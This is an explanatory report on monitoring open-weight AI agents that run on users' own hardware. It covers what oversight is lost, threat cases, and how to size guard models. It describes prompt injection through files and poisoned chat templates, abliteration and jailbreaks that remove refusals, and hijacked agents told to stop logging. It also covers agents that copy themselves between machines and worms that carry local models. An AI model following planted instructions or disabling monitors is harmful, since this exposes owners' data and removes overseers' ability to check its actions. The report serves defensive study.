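# Safety monitoring for open-weight agents run entirely on users' own hardware

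## What oversight disappears when an agent runs on the user's own machine

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or *weights*, anyone may download, run and modify. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which the model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. Many agents use a model that a company runs in its own data centre, and much practical AI oversight happens there because the company can refuse a request, record it or close the account that sent it. In a *fully local deployment*, the model, the surrounding software and the stored data are all on hardware that the user or the user's organisation controls, so no outside company runs the model.

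### One task, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small firm wants a folder of 300 scanned invoices sorted by supplier, with a list of the unpaid ones. The owner types this into a *harness*, the program around the model that feeds it text, executes its requests and returns the results. The harness adds a description of the available tools (list a folder, open a file, move a file) and passes everything to the model. The model responds with a *tool call*, a short structured request, in this case to list the folder. The harness runs the command, adds the 300 file names to the text and sends it all back to the model. Further tool calls open the first invoice and move it into a folder for that supplier. After several hundred rounds, the model produces a closing message instead of a tool call, and the loop stops.

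The model produces only text, so every effect on the disk goes through the harness. The contents of the files enter the same stream of text as the owner's instruction. If an invoice contains an instruction to email the firm's bank details to a stranger, the model may follow it. This attack is called prompt injection.

The agent loop doesn't depend on where the model runs. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the download page for a 30-billion-parameter agent model from August 2026, has the user start a small server program on their computer and then point a harness such as OpenClaw or Hermes Agent at it. The local server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's hosted service, so moving from a rented model to a local one can require only changing an address in a settings file. In one of Meta's examples, the field for the customer's access key is set to "none".

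### What a hosting company can do, and what becomes of it

A company that hosts a model can filter both requests and replies, because they pass through its servers. On a local machine, the text travels between two programs that the user installed. The user can add a filter, and Meta recommends extra guardrails, including human confirmation of irreversible actions. But some of Meta's own safety tests covered Muse Glimmer together with filters on prompts and responses, while the files it lists for release are the weights, compressed copies, an image encoder and a small model that speeds up generation. Someone who follows the installation steps therefore gets the model without the filters. The guardrails also matter for the invoices, since Meta reports that 28.4% of attacks on Muse Glimmer succeeded in Siren AgentDojo, a prompt-injection test. The downloaded model does keep its safety training,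 which is in the weights until somebody alters them.

Logging survives in a weaker form when an agent runs locally. With a hosted model, every reasoning step generates a call that the provider can log, as *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) explains in its study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control. The provider's record has gaps, since some providers let business customers switch off the logging of inputs and outputs. A local server and harness can keep logs just as detailed, but the *machine controller*, the person or organisation with administrator rights over the hardware, can change or delete them, along with any software on the machine. Such logs are adequate for a firm checking what its agent did with the invoices last night, but close to useless against a machine controller who wants to hide what the agent did.

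Running an agent on the user's own machine removes the ability to compare accounts. A host may notice the same odd request arriving from forty customers, or one project split into harmless-looking pieces among several accounts. Bollinger and colleagues point out that when a vendor builds an agent into a product, only the vendor sees patterns across its whole client base, while each client sees a filtered view of its own activity. A home computer holds only one user's history, so there is nothing to compare it with. An organisation that runs one model server for all its staff recovers a little of this ability, but only among its own staff.

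Bans fail because running the model requires no account that could be closed. An employer can still take away an employee's access to the office server, and outside services can close the accounts an agent uses, but neither step stops the model from running. For example, an email company can suspend a mailbox that sends spam, whatever software wrote the messages.

Updates become voluntary. A host that discovers a new way around its safeguards can change them for every customer the same day, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new file and rely on users to download it. Early versions of Muse Glimmer's files had a small, harmless fault that could leave a conflicting line in the model's instructions. Meta fixed it and asked people who had downloaded the files to do so again, but anyone who missed the notice still has the old ones. A safety fix could be missed in the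 same way, and some users would also have a reason to avoid it.

The clearest loss is the ability to withdraw a model. A host can switch off a dangerous model. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that once a model has been downloaded, the developer cannot recall it and there is no "kill switch". Taking down the download page stops new downloads from that page but does not affect existing copies. Meta's page for the compressed Muse Glimmer files showed 136,783 downloads in one month.

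A willing machine controller can rebuild much of this oversight, including filters, logs, access rights and prompt updates. But nobody can locally recreate a second party with its own view of events and the power to act against the machine controller's wishes.

### Local, hybrid and offline

People use "local" loosely, for agents that differ greatly in who can see what they do. For example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code runs in a terminal on the user's computer with direct access to the files there, but relies on Anthropic's servers for all its reasoning. Bollinger and colleagues class this as hybrid execution. The provider keeps all its controls over the text it receives, while records of what happened on the disk stay with the user.

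| Set-up | Where the model runs | Who can record its inputs and outputs | What leaves the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | A company's servers | The company and the user | All text the harness sends to the model, plus any web traffic |
| Fully local, online | The user's hardware | The user | Only what the agent's tools send out |
| Fully local, offline | The user's hardware | The user | Nothing over a network |

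An open-weight model still has a provider when a company hosts it, and that company can log the traffic through its servers and cut it off. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models, had open weights in August 2026.

An agent without a provider can still use the network. The invoice agent may run on a model in the next room and still look up exchange rates, log in to a supplier's website and send reminders. Websites and mail services can see this activity, but it looks like ordinary traffic. One engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that a local agent on a consumer device leaves traces indistinguishable from those of a person using the same machine, browser and connection. A hybrid agent is easier to detect because it contacts a known AI company at every step, but so many legitimate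 developers do the same that the contact alone proves little.

### What runs on hardware people own

How much this loss of oversight matters depends on what a local model can do. Several of the practitioners whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed were unimpressed by local models. One who builds AI products called models on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 "really not that smart". Bollinger and colleagues therefore place much of their hope for detection in the few companies that run the most capable models. These are the impressions of a handful of people, published in June 2026, and measurements point to a shorter lead over local models than the interviews suggest.

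In August 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top-end gaming graphics card then priced under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The estimate is now more than a year old, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, includes no newer one for consumer cards.

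A rough check suggests that the range still held this spring. In April 2026, Google released Gemma 4 31B, which fits on such a card once compressed. In Meta's comparison, it scored 85.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The first closed model to score higher in Epoch AI's August 2025 data is Grok 4, released in July 2025, so the lag is just under nine months. This is only one test, with scores near the maximum and measured by different organisations, so it probably makes the small model look better than it is.

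For open models of any size, the lag is shorter. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The previous October, it had estimated a lag of about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the newest figures, based on when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

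These numbers depend a good deal on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The private tests seem the better guide to unfamiliar work. On cyber skills alone, Barry puts the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

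Most people cannot run the leading models at home. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. Among the July 2026 releases that the investor Tunguz lists, Inkling has 975 billion and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, roughly a hundred times as many as the models people run on a gaming card. Models this large need a server with several specialised processors, which a company or university may own but a household generally does not. In September 2026, Mozilla compared models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. The best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on one graphics card scored 23 below. The gap varies by test. In Meta's tests, Muse Glimmer nearly matched Kimi K3 on multiple-choice biology questions (86.5% against 89.1%) but scored well below it on VCT, a harder virology test (37% against 48%).

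The small models are still real agents. The compressed Muse Glimmer is a 17-gigabyte file for a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and Meta puts the average loss from compression at 1%. On an RTX 5090 it generates about 75 tokens (word fragments) a second, or 233 with the helper model. It solves 76% of the real software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B solves 77.2%. Both do badly on a benchmark of banking tasks, scoring 23.5 and 16.7 respectively.

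Newer models appeared in November. Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines, has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each word. It generates about 200 tokens a second on two older gaming cards, according to Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026), but in the first independent test of real coding work it read the code and then failed to edit any files. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* describes an agent model that takes up 5.9 gigabytes, small enough for many ordinary laptops. Local models can also improve with little change in hardware. In *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the index score of the best open model that runs on a 128-gigabyte MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026.

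So a good desktop computer can do the invoice job, though not yet reliably. A monitoring plan that assumes capable agents must call a large company's servers holds for the very best models, but for fewer and fewer of the models below them.

### Why people choose local operation

People usually run an agent on their own machine for privacy. An agent that manages a schedule, drafts messages and organises files "needs deep access to personal context", according to Meta's launch text, reprinted by IT-Online. Invoices contain bank details, prices and customers' names, and a firm may not want to send them to another company or may have promised not to. Hedlin says businesses are drawn to open-weight models partly because they want to keep proprietary data on systems they control.

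Some users have no dependable connection. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. That model is not an agent, but the same need to work offline exists on ships, at remote sites and on networks that organisations keep off the internet.

Cost is a more doubtful advantage. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists savings among the reasons to run the model locally, and someone who already owns the graphics card pays only for electricity. But high infrastructure and computing costs were the most common difficulty with open models in Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, at 27%. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees also said the price of computer memory had tripled between 2024 and early 2026.

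The last reason people run models locally is that a file on their own disk stays as it is. A hosting company can retrain a model, tighten its filters or retire it, so a firm that has spent weeks checking how an agent handles its accounts may find that the agent's behaviour has changed. But the permanence of a local file also prevents the developer from updating or withdrawing the model, so a rule that restored the developer's power to change local models would remove part of the reason people run them.

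### Where something can still be observed

Without a host, four places remain to monitor the agent, and one is inside the model. Anyone who holds the weights can read the numbers the model computes while producing each word and train a detector on them. Local operation therefore adds a form of oversight that customers of a closed hosted model normally don't have.

The harness is the next place to check what an agent does, and the most practical one for most deployers (the people or organisations that put an agent to use). Every tool call passes through the harness in readable form before it runs, so a check there can let the agent move an invoice but stop it from emailing one.

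The operating system and the network connection sit beneath the harness. A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or contact a website, and monitoring tools can record each of these actions. Bollinger and colleagues note that these records remain reliable even if the agent tampers with its own logs. However, only someone with privileged access to the machine can obtain them, and they offer no protection if whoever controls the machine turns the recording off.

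Outsiders can often observe a locally run agent only through the websites it visits, the mail it sends, the code it contributes to public projects, and the people its actions affect. Bollinger and colleagues cite earlier work by Chan and colleagues on incident reports, which are especially valuable for these agents because no intermediary is watching them. If the invoice agent sends a supplier's bank details to a stranger, a complaint from that supplier may be the only outside sign that anything happened.

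## Deciding whom the monitoring has to work against

Whoever controls a machine can switch off any monitor running on it, so it helps to settle first who might cause the harm and whether they control the machine. A firm worried that its invoice agent will delete the wrong files can get most of what it needs from monitors on its own computer. Police worried about a fraudster who runs the same agent at home get nothing from such monitors unless the fraudster is careless.

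### Five cases

The easiest case is an owner who wants the agent to behave and an agent that makes a mistake, such as filing an invoice under the wrong supplier or deleting the originals after copying them. Neither the owner nor the agent is trying to disable the monitors, so the owner can use all four places of observation, though some will help more than others. An activation probe, which is a detector trained on the model's internal numbers, can be used to look for a property such as harmful intent, but an honest mistake involves no such intent. A harness that asks the owner before every deletion lets the owner stop a mistaken one, whatever its cause.

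Prompt injection brings in an attacker who has no account on the machine and can act only through the agent, with the rights the owner gave it. If the agent runs under a restricted account and the monitor runs under a different one, the attacker can't use planted text to switch the monitor off. If the owner runs the agent as administrator to avoid permission errors, the attacker can use planted text to tell the agent to stop the logging before doing anything else.

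On an office computer, the employer usually holds the administrator rights, so an employee who misuses an agent can't turn off the operating system's records or the network filter. The employee may still get around monitors tied to one model or harness by starting another. For example, if the office checks its approved agent with a guard model, a separate model that judges whether a proposed action is allowed, the guard model never receives the tool calls of a second agent that the employee downloaded. The employer has to block unapproved programs or rely on the operating system's records. Neither works if the employee has administrator rights, as programmers often do, or copies the files to a home computer.

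An owner who intends harm has full access to the system and can delete the guard model, rewrite the harness, stop the recording and retrain the model. Only observations made outside the owner's hardware are beyond the owner's control.

When malicious software runs a model on someone else's computer, the person who controls the machine is the victim and wants the monitoring to work. The malware has its own harness, so checks built into the victim's agent don't apply to it. The operating system records the malware's actions, but only until the malware obtains administrator rights. After that, the victim can trust only equipment that the malware hasn't reached, such as an office firewall.

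| Case | Inside the model | Harness | Operating system and network connection | Outside services and people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing owner, agent errs | Available, but weak against honest mistakes | Available | Available | Available |
| Willing owner, attacker hijacks agent | Available if the agent can't change it | Available if the agent can't change it | Available if the agent lacks administrator rights | Available |
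| Employee on employer's machine | Approved model only | Approved harness only | Available if the employee lacks administrator rights | Available |
| Owner intends harm | Owner can remove it | Owner can remove it | Owner can switch it off | Available |
| Malware on a victim's machine | None on the malware's model | None on the malware's harness | Available until the malware gains administrator rights; separate network equipment for longer | Available |

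### Testing the rule

The table is based on the rule that monitoring on a machine works only against people and programs that don't control the machine. Control means the rights someone has at the time, regardless of who bought the computer. So an owner who wants monitoring can lose its protection by giving the agent too much access, and an employer keeps that protection on a laptop that an employee carries all day.

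Even logs that an owner can delete may help investigators who later seize the computer, because a careless owner may forget to delete them or not know where they are. Such logs help only after the harm has happened, and only with people who don't expect a search.

Another exception is the unskilled misuser who downloads a model and keeps its default settings. The model's safety training is still in the weights, and this person doesn't know how to remove it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested this kind of protection in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it appeared in June 2026. With its built-in safeguards in place, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 single requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most when the testers used the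 most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a refusal.

They then gave it ten longer tasks, each with up to 300 turns, in which it had to develop a working attack on a known software flaw. It never refused. CAISI interprets this to mean that the safeguards respond to openly malicious framing and don't fully prevent help with offensive work that lacks it. Much of this work is the same for an attacker and a security tester, so a model can't easily tell them apart. The default settings therefore stop someone who asks a question that states a criminal purpose, but do much less to stop someone who gives an agent a technical task.

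Even the protection against blunt questions is weak. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because it tested only prompting, and open-weight models are also vulnerable to *abliteration*, a way of altering the weights to remove refusals. An unskilled misuser can download an altered copy that someone else has published.

### What a hostile owner can do

How much the hostile case matters depends on what these models can do for an attacker. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking skills of open and closed models. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Eighteen of the tasks were within reach of a technically minded person with little security experience, and eight were at expert level. AISI also ran the models on simulated networks.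 One of these tests, "The Last Ones", was a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert around 20 hours.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model five months older. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten months for the open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also thinks the tests slightly understate the open models' abilities, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.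 Barry's later estimate of six to seven months, for the newer GLM-5.3, uses a different index and falls at the top of AISI's range.

The safeguards hardly affected the testing. V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). The testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times, which an unskilled misuser would also think to do.

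Cost wasn't much of an obstacle either. One run on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at the developers' advertised prices. AISI estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro $0.28. But these are prices for hosted models, so anyone who pays them has a host. An attacker who wants to avoid one has to pay for hardware instead, and AISI gives no figure for that.

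AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The next big release, Moonshot's Kimi K3, gave a partial answer. In a joint assessment updated in August, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the strongest models ran code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

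The two institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and it already has access. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path deliberately built through it, so a well-run company is a harder target than the scores suggest. Moonshot seems to have taken the concern seriously, since it reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A missing skill is a better safeguard against a hostile owner than a refusal, because the owner can't restore the skill by changing a setting.

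### What the hardware requirement changes for home users

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on H200, B200 and B300 processors, which are made for data centres, and Kimi K3 is larger than anything a household could expect to run. The four-to-seven-month lag therefore applies to a company, a university, a government or a well-funded criminal group. A hostile individual with a gaming card would have to use a weaker model or run a stronger one on someone else's computer.

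Renting a hosted model brings back the host's oversight and leaves a payment trail for investigators, as Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* points out. Attackers respond by stealing access or finding free or unguarded services. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported the same mixture in November 2026, in a passage quoted in Whitehouse's *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026). It described real incidents in which AI agents tried one known weakness after another across organisations' public-facing systems, using "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models. Some systems went down and attackers got into others. The attacks came faster and went on for longer. The quoted passage doesn't specify where the open models were running, and the organisations under attack may have had no way to tell.

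The weaker models aren't harmless. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could break into a vulnerable machine over a network and set up a working copy of itself there, including the model. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts on one A100, a data-centre card with more memory than a gaming card. A larger model from the same family succeeded in only 6 to 19%. When the task was to copy Qwen's weights, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also succeeded in 33% of attempts, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in 81%. People do run compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B on gaming cards, though compression may lower the success rate. The targets had known types of flaw, so the 33% rate doesn't predict success against ordinary computers, but it is a reason not to treat the price of a server as a safety measure.

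The great majority of home users intend no harm. The hardware requirement also means that test results for the strongest open models, good or bad, don't describe the models these users run. This matters most for hijacking.

### How often willing owners' agents go wrong

CAISI's hijacking test put GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and hid malicious instructions in them. The test used four attacker goals and 31 publicly known attacks, keeping the best attack for each combination of goal and hiding place. None of them succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly generated new attacks against the model it was testing. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. This ranking is tentative because the second test had only one attacker goal and one hiding place.

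This is little comfort to an owner with one graphics card. In Meta's tests, more than a quarter of the attacks on Muse Glimmer succeeded. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but both are reasons to plan for some hijackings to succeed. An attacker who can keep trying, as CAISI's automated system did, will do better than results from the list of public attacks suggest.

Hijackers can also get in through the model file. In November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). Five contained malicious files in GGUF, the usual format for local models. Two hid a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The other three hid an instruction meant to make the owner's agent fetch and run a script from the internet.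 This instruction was in the chat template, a part of the file that the local software applies to every prompt, so the agent could receive it without opening a suspicious email or web page. A filter that checks only incoming documents would miss it.

Five repositories is a tiny share of more than three million, and there were fewer infections than the 2,428 downloads Düzgün counted, despite the title, because some downloads will have come from automated systems and some people never run what they download. But the case shows how slowly a recall works without a host. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. One of the files was still available that day from Ollama, another popular source of local models, where it had been downloaded 173 times.

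At least four of the five repositories had names advertising "uncensored" or "abliterated" models. Someone who looks for a model without refusals, for good reasons or bad, may therefore become the victim of a hijacking. In that case, even a hostile owner would benefit from a monitor.

Accidents are harder to count than hijackings. When a local agent deletes a folder, its owner has nobody in particular to tell, and a firm may prefer to keep quiet. Public incident counts will therefore be too low, by an unknown amount. Success rates on tests are a crude substitute because they don't separate the many failures that only leave work undone from the more damaging ones, where the agent takes a wrong action that the owner can't reverse.

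For a small firm, mistakes and hijackings are probably the cases to plan for. In both, the firm controls the machine and has good reason to keep the monitors on, so it only needs to stop the agent from switching them off.

### Malware that carries or finds its own model

Malware can use a model on its victims' machines, as Guan, Blanchard and colleagues showed in the laboratory in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). They built a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It relied on an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. When the worm captured a machine with a suitable processor, it installed the model there and used it to direct copies of the worm on weaker machines. The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. On average, it gained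 elevated access to 23 machines and copied itself to 20. It also read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended.

No provider could have refused the worm's requests or closed its account. The elevated access it gained matters just as much for monitoring, because a program needs such access to turn off the monitors on a machine. The experiment doesn't show how long those monitors would last, since Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of covering its tracks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the result as better evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can hide. It also notes that defenders can still stop the spread by dividing up the network, isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and fixing the flaws. Several of these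 measures work from outside the infected machine, in line with the rule about control.

A worm that brings its own model has to move a file of several gigabytes, which somebody may notice. Malware can avoid this by using a model already on the computer. Google, for example, includes a small model called Gemini Nano in Chrome for jobs such as summarising pages. In *Living off the Local Model*, Lucas (2026) used it in a simulated break-in to find confidential material on a computer and prepare it for theft, with no action by the user. Network monitoring doesn't reveal the model's use because it runs on the device. A monitor in the operating system has a better chance of detecting it, because other programs still have to start the model and open the files.

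There is much less evidence from real attacks. In early 2026 Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, knew of no malware in the wild that ran an agent locally, and thought attackers still had serious trouble deploying local models on their targets. In November 2025 Google reported malware from real operations that used AI command-line tools already on the victim's computer to search for passwords and other secrets. But such tools often send their text to a hosted model, so a provider may have been able to see it.

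The most advanced recorded case also depends on hosts. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) is the first report of malware that makes its decisions without a human operator. The malware does this by consulting DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini, and can continue if one of the four services is unavailable, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). Using four services makes it harder to shut down, but each provider can still cut off its access, which would not be possible if the malware used a local model.

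Counts of AI malware can mislead. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, PromptLock, an early example of ransomware that uses a language model, was a university experiment that the security firm ESET at first mistook for a live threat. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples linked to AI and found only 12 on customers' computers. Most of the rest were research code, security tests or ordinary malware with an AI brand name. The records from those computers are good evidence that local-model malware was rare a year and a half ago. But they end in June 2025, and small models have improved a great deal since then, so they are weak evidence of how common it is now.

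## Choosing a monitor the machine can run

A firm that monitors its own agent can install any monitor that fits on its computer, but the agent already takes up most of a gaming card's memory. Each check also takes time, and each false alarm interrupts someone. The firm can use simple arithmetic to rule out many monitors before downloading any.

### Memory

The weights of a model take up:

parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 = bytes

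A 27-billion-parameter agent needs 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, the usual format for published models, but only 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Compressing a model by storing each weight with fewer bits is called *quantization*.

The model also stores numbers for every token it has processed, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. This stored context takes up:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

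The 2 is for the two lists of numbers, called keys and values. Each layer has several heads, each with its own lists, and the head size is the length of one list.

Only layers that store keys and values for each token add to the memory a longer context needs. The model card that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published in August 2026 for Qwen3.8-27B lists 64 layers, but only every fourth layer, 16 in all, stores keys and values for each token. The other 48 keep a summary of fixed size. Each of the 16 has 4 key-value heads of size 256. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes, and a context of 32,768 tokens takes about 2.1 GB. The longest context the model supports without special settings, 262,144 tokens, would take about 17.2 GB, more than the 4-bit weights.

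On a card with 24 GB, the 4-bit weights and the shorter context leave about 8.4 GB free. A guard model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB at 16 bits, which is too much to fit. At 4 bits, it takes 4 GB and a guard with 2 billion parameters takes 1 GB. Either may fit, although the guard also needs memory for its own context and the computer's display uses some of the card's memory.

Leaving some memory spare is sensible because files described as 4-bit usually average slightly more than 4 bits per weight, since they include scaling factors and often keep a few layers at higher precision. The compressed Muse Glimmer, for example, has 30 billion parameters in 17 GB, or about 4.5 bits per weight. An owner who runs out of graphics memory can shorten the agent's context, pick a smaller guard, or run the guard on the CPU, which is slower but uses main memory.

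### Delay

The time a monitor adds to a task is the delay per check times the number of checks. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a delay of 0.6 seconds per check for a 4-billion-parameter guard that judges each tool call before it runs. The agents in their test made 4.22 calls per task on average, so the guard added about 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the total time. Most people wouldn't notice that, but if the invoice agent makes two calls for each of its 300 invoices, the same guard adds six minutes.

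A guard's delay depends largely on how much it writes. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) timed two guards on the same Nvidia A40, a data-centre card. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B wrote about three tokens per verdict, only enough to label the step safe or unsafe, and took 0.15 seconds. The Safety Sentry guard wrote 78 tokens on average, including a reason and sometimes a question for the user, and took 1.57 seconds. The agent needed 3.75 seconds per step. The longer verdict is easier to act on, because an owner who sees only "unsafe" has to reread the whole history to find out what was wrong.

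Owners can roughly convert such figures to their own hardware. Zheng and colleagues' guard produced about 195 tokens in 0.6 seconds, or about 325 a second. On a card that generates 100 tokens a second, the same verdict would take about two seconds, and the invoice job almost 20 minutes longer.

### False alarms

If a monitor wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* harmless steps is:

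1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, a task with 50 harmless steps has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. The invoice job, with 600 steps, has a 99.8% chance of at least one and averages six. To keep the chance below 10% over 600 steps, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless step in 5,700.

The formula assumes that each step is independent, which isn't quite right. An invoice agent makes nearly the same move 300 times, so a guard that accepts the first will probably accept the rest, and one that wrongly flags the first may flag them all. Runs with no false alarms are therefore more common than the formula predicts, but runs that do have false alarms tend to have more of them.

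False alarms also make real ones easier to ignore. Suppose one step in 10,000 is harmful, and the guard catches every harmful step but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The owner then gets about 100 false alarms for each real one, and may well stop reading the alerts before the real one arrives.

### Guard models compared

Zheng and colleagues compared their guard with several others on two sets of individual agent actions. TS-Bench-Dojo covers agents exposed to prompt injection, and TS-Bench-Harm covers agents whose users ask for something harmful. For each set, the table gives accuracy, which is the share of correct verdicts, and F1, which combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of unsafe actions that the guard catches. A guard that never raises an alarm has an F1 of zero.

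| Guard | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Injection: accuracy / F1 | Harmful requests: accuracy / F1 | Delay per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 4 billion | 2 GB | 95.7 / 93.0 | 73.8 / 75.2 | 0.60 s |
| TS-Guard | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 91.7 / 83.5 | 76.2 / 76.4 | 0.92 s |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (general model) | 4 billion | 2 GB | 86.6 / 72.6 | 72.1 / 65.9 | – |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 65.2 / 61.2 | 56.4 / 69.8 | 0.90 s |
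| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2 GB | 53.7 / 55.6 | 51.2 / 66.6 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 4 GB | 73.0 / 26.1 | 82.2 / 82.3 | 0.15 s (A40) |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 4 GB | 71.1 / 0.0 | 80.0 / 77.3 | – |

The memory column comes from the formula above. Quantizing a guard may lower its scores a little. The delay for Llama Guard 3 comes from *SAFETY SENTRY*. The other delays come from vLLM, which is designed for servers, so a home computer may well be slower.

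Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, the best-known models in the table, were built to moderate conversations. They do well when a user asks for something harmful but badly when an agent has been hijacked, which matters more to a firm sorting its own invoices. Qwen3Guard scored 71.1% accuracy on the injection test but had an F1 of zero, because it caught none of the unsafe actions and was right only about harmless ones. A buyer who reads only the accuracy figure could end up with a monitor that gives no protection against injection.

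A monitor's training matters more than its size. StepGuard has 4 billion parameters and slightly outscores GPT-5.4, a large hosted model, on the injection test. To train it, Zheng and colleagues generated groups of examples that share the same history up to one risky step. In one version the agent takes the harmful action, and in others it refuses or finds a safe way to continue. They added harmless tasks that use the same tools, so the guard couldn't learn to flag an action just because it used a particular tool.

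They then tested the guards with a working agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On AgentDojo, a prompt-injection test, 25.1% of attacks succeeded with no guard and 1.2% with StepGuard, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without a guard. On AgentDyn, a harder test of the same kind, StepGuard reduced successful attacks from 21.2% to 9.3%, but completed tasks also fell, from 73.3% to 66.7%. Even Qwen3-4B, which had no special training as a guard, halved the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 12.3%.

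The developers ran these tests on their own guard. On 100 agent records that people had checked by hand, StepGuard classified 82 correctly, well below its score on the injection test but far better than TS-Guard (56) and AgentDoG (57). Zheng and colleagues also didn't test attackers who adapt to the guard, so 1.2% is probably optimistic.

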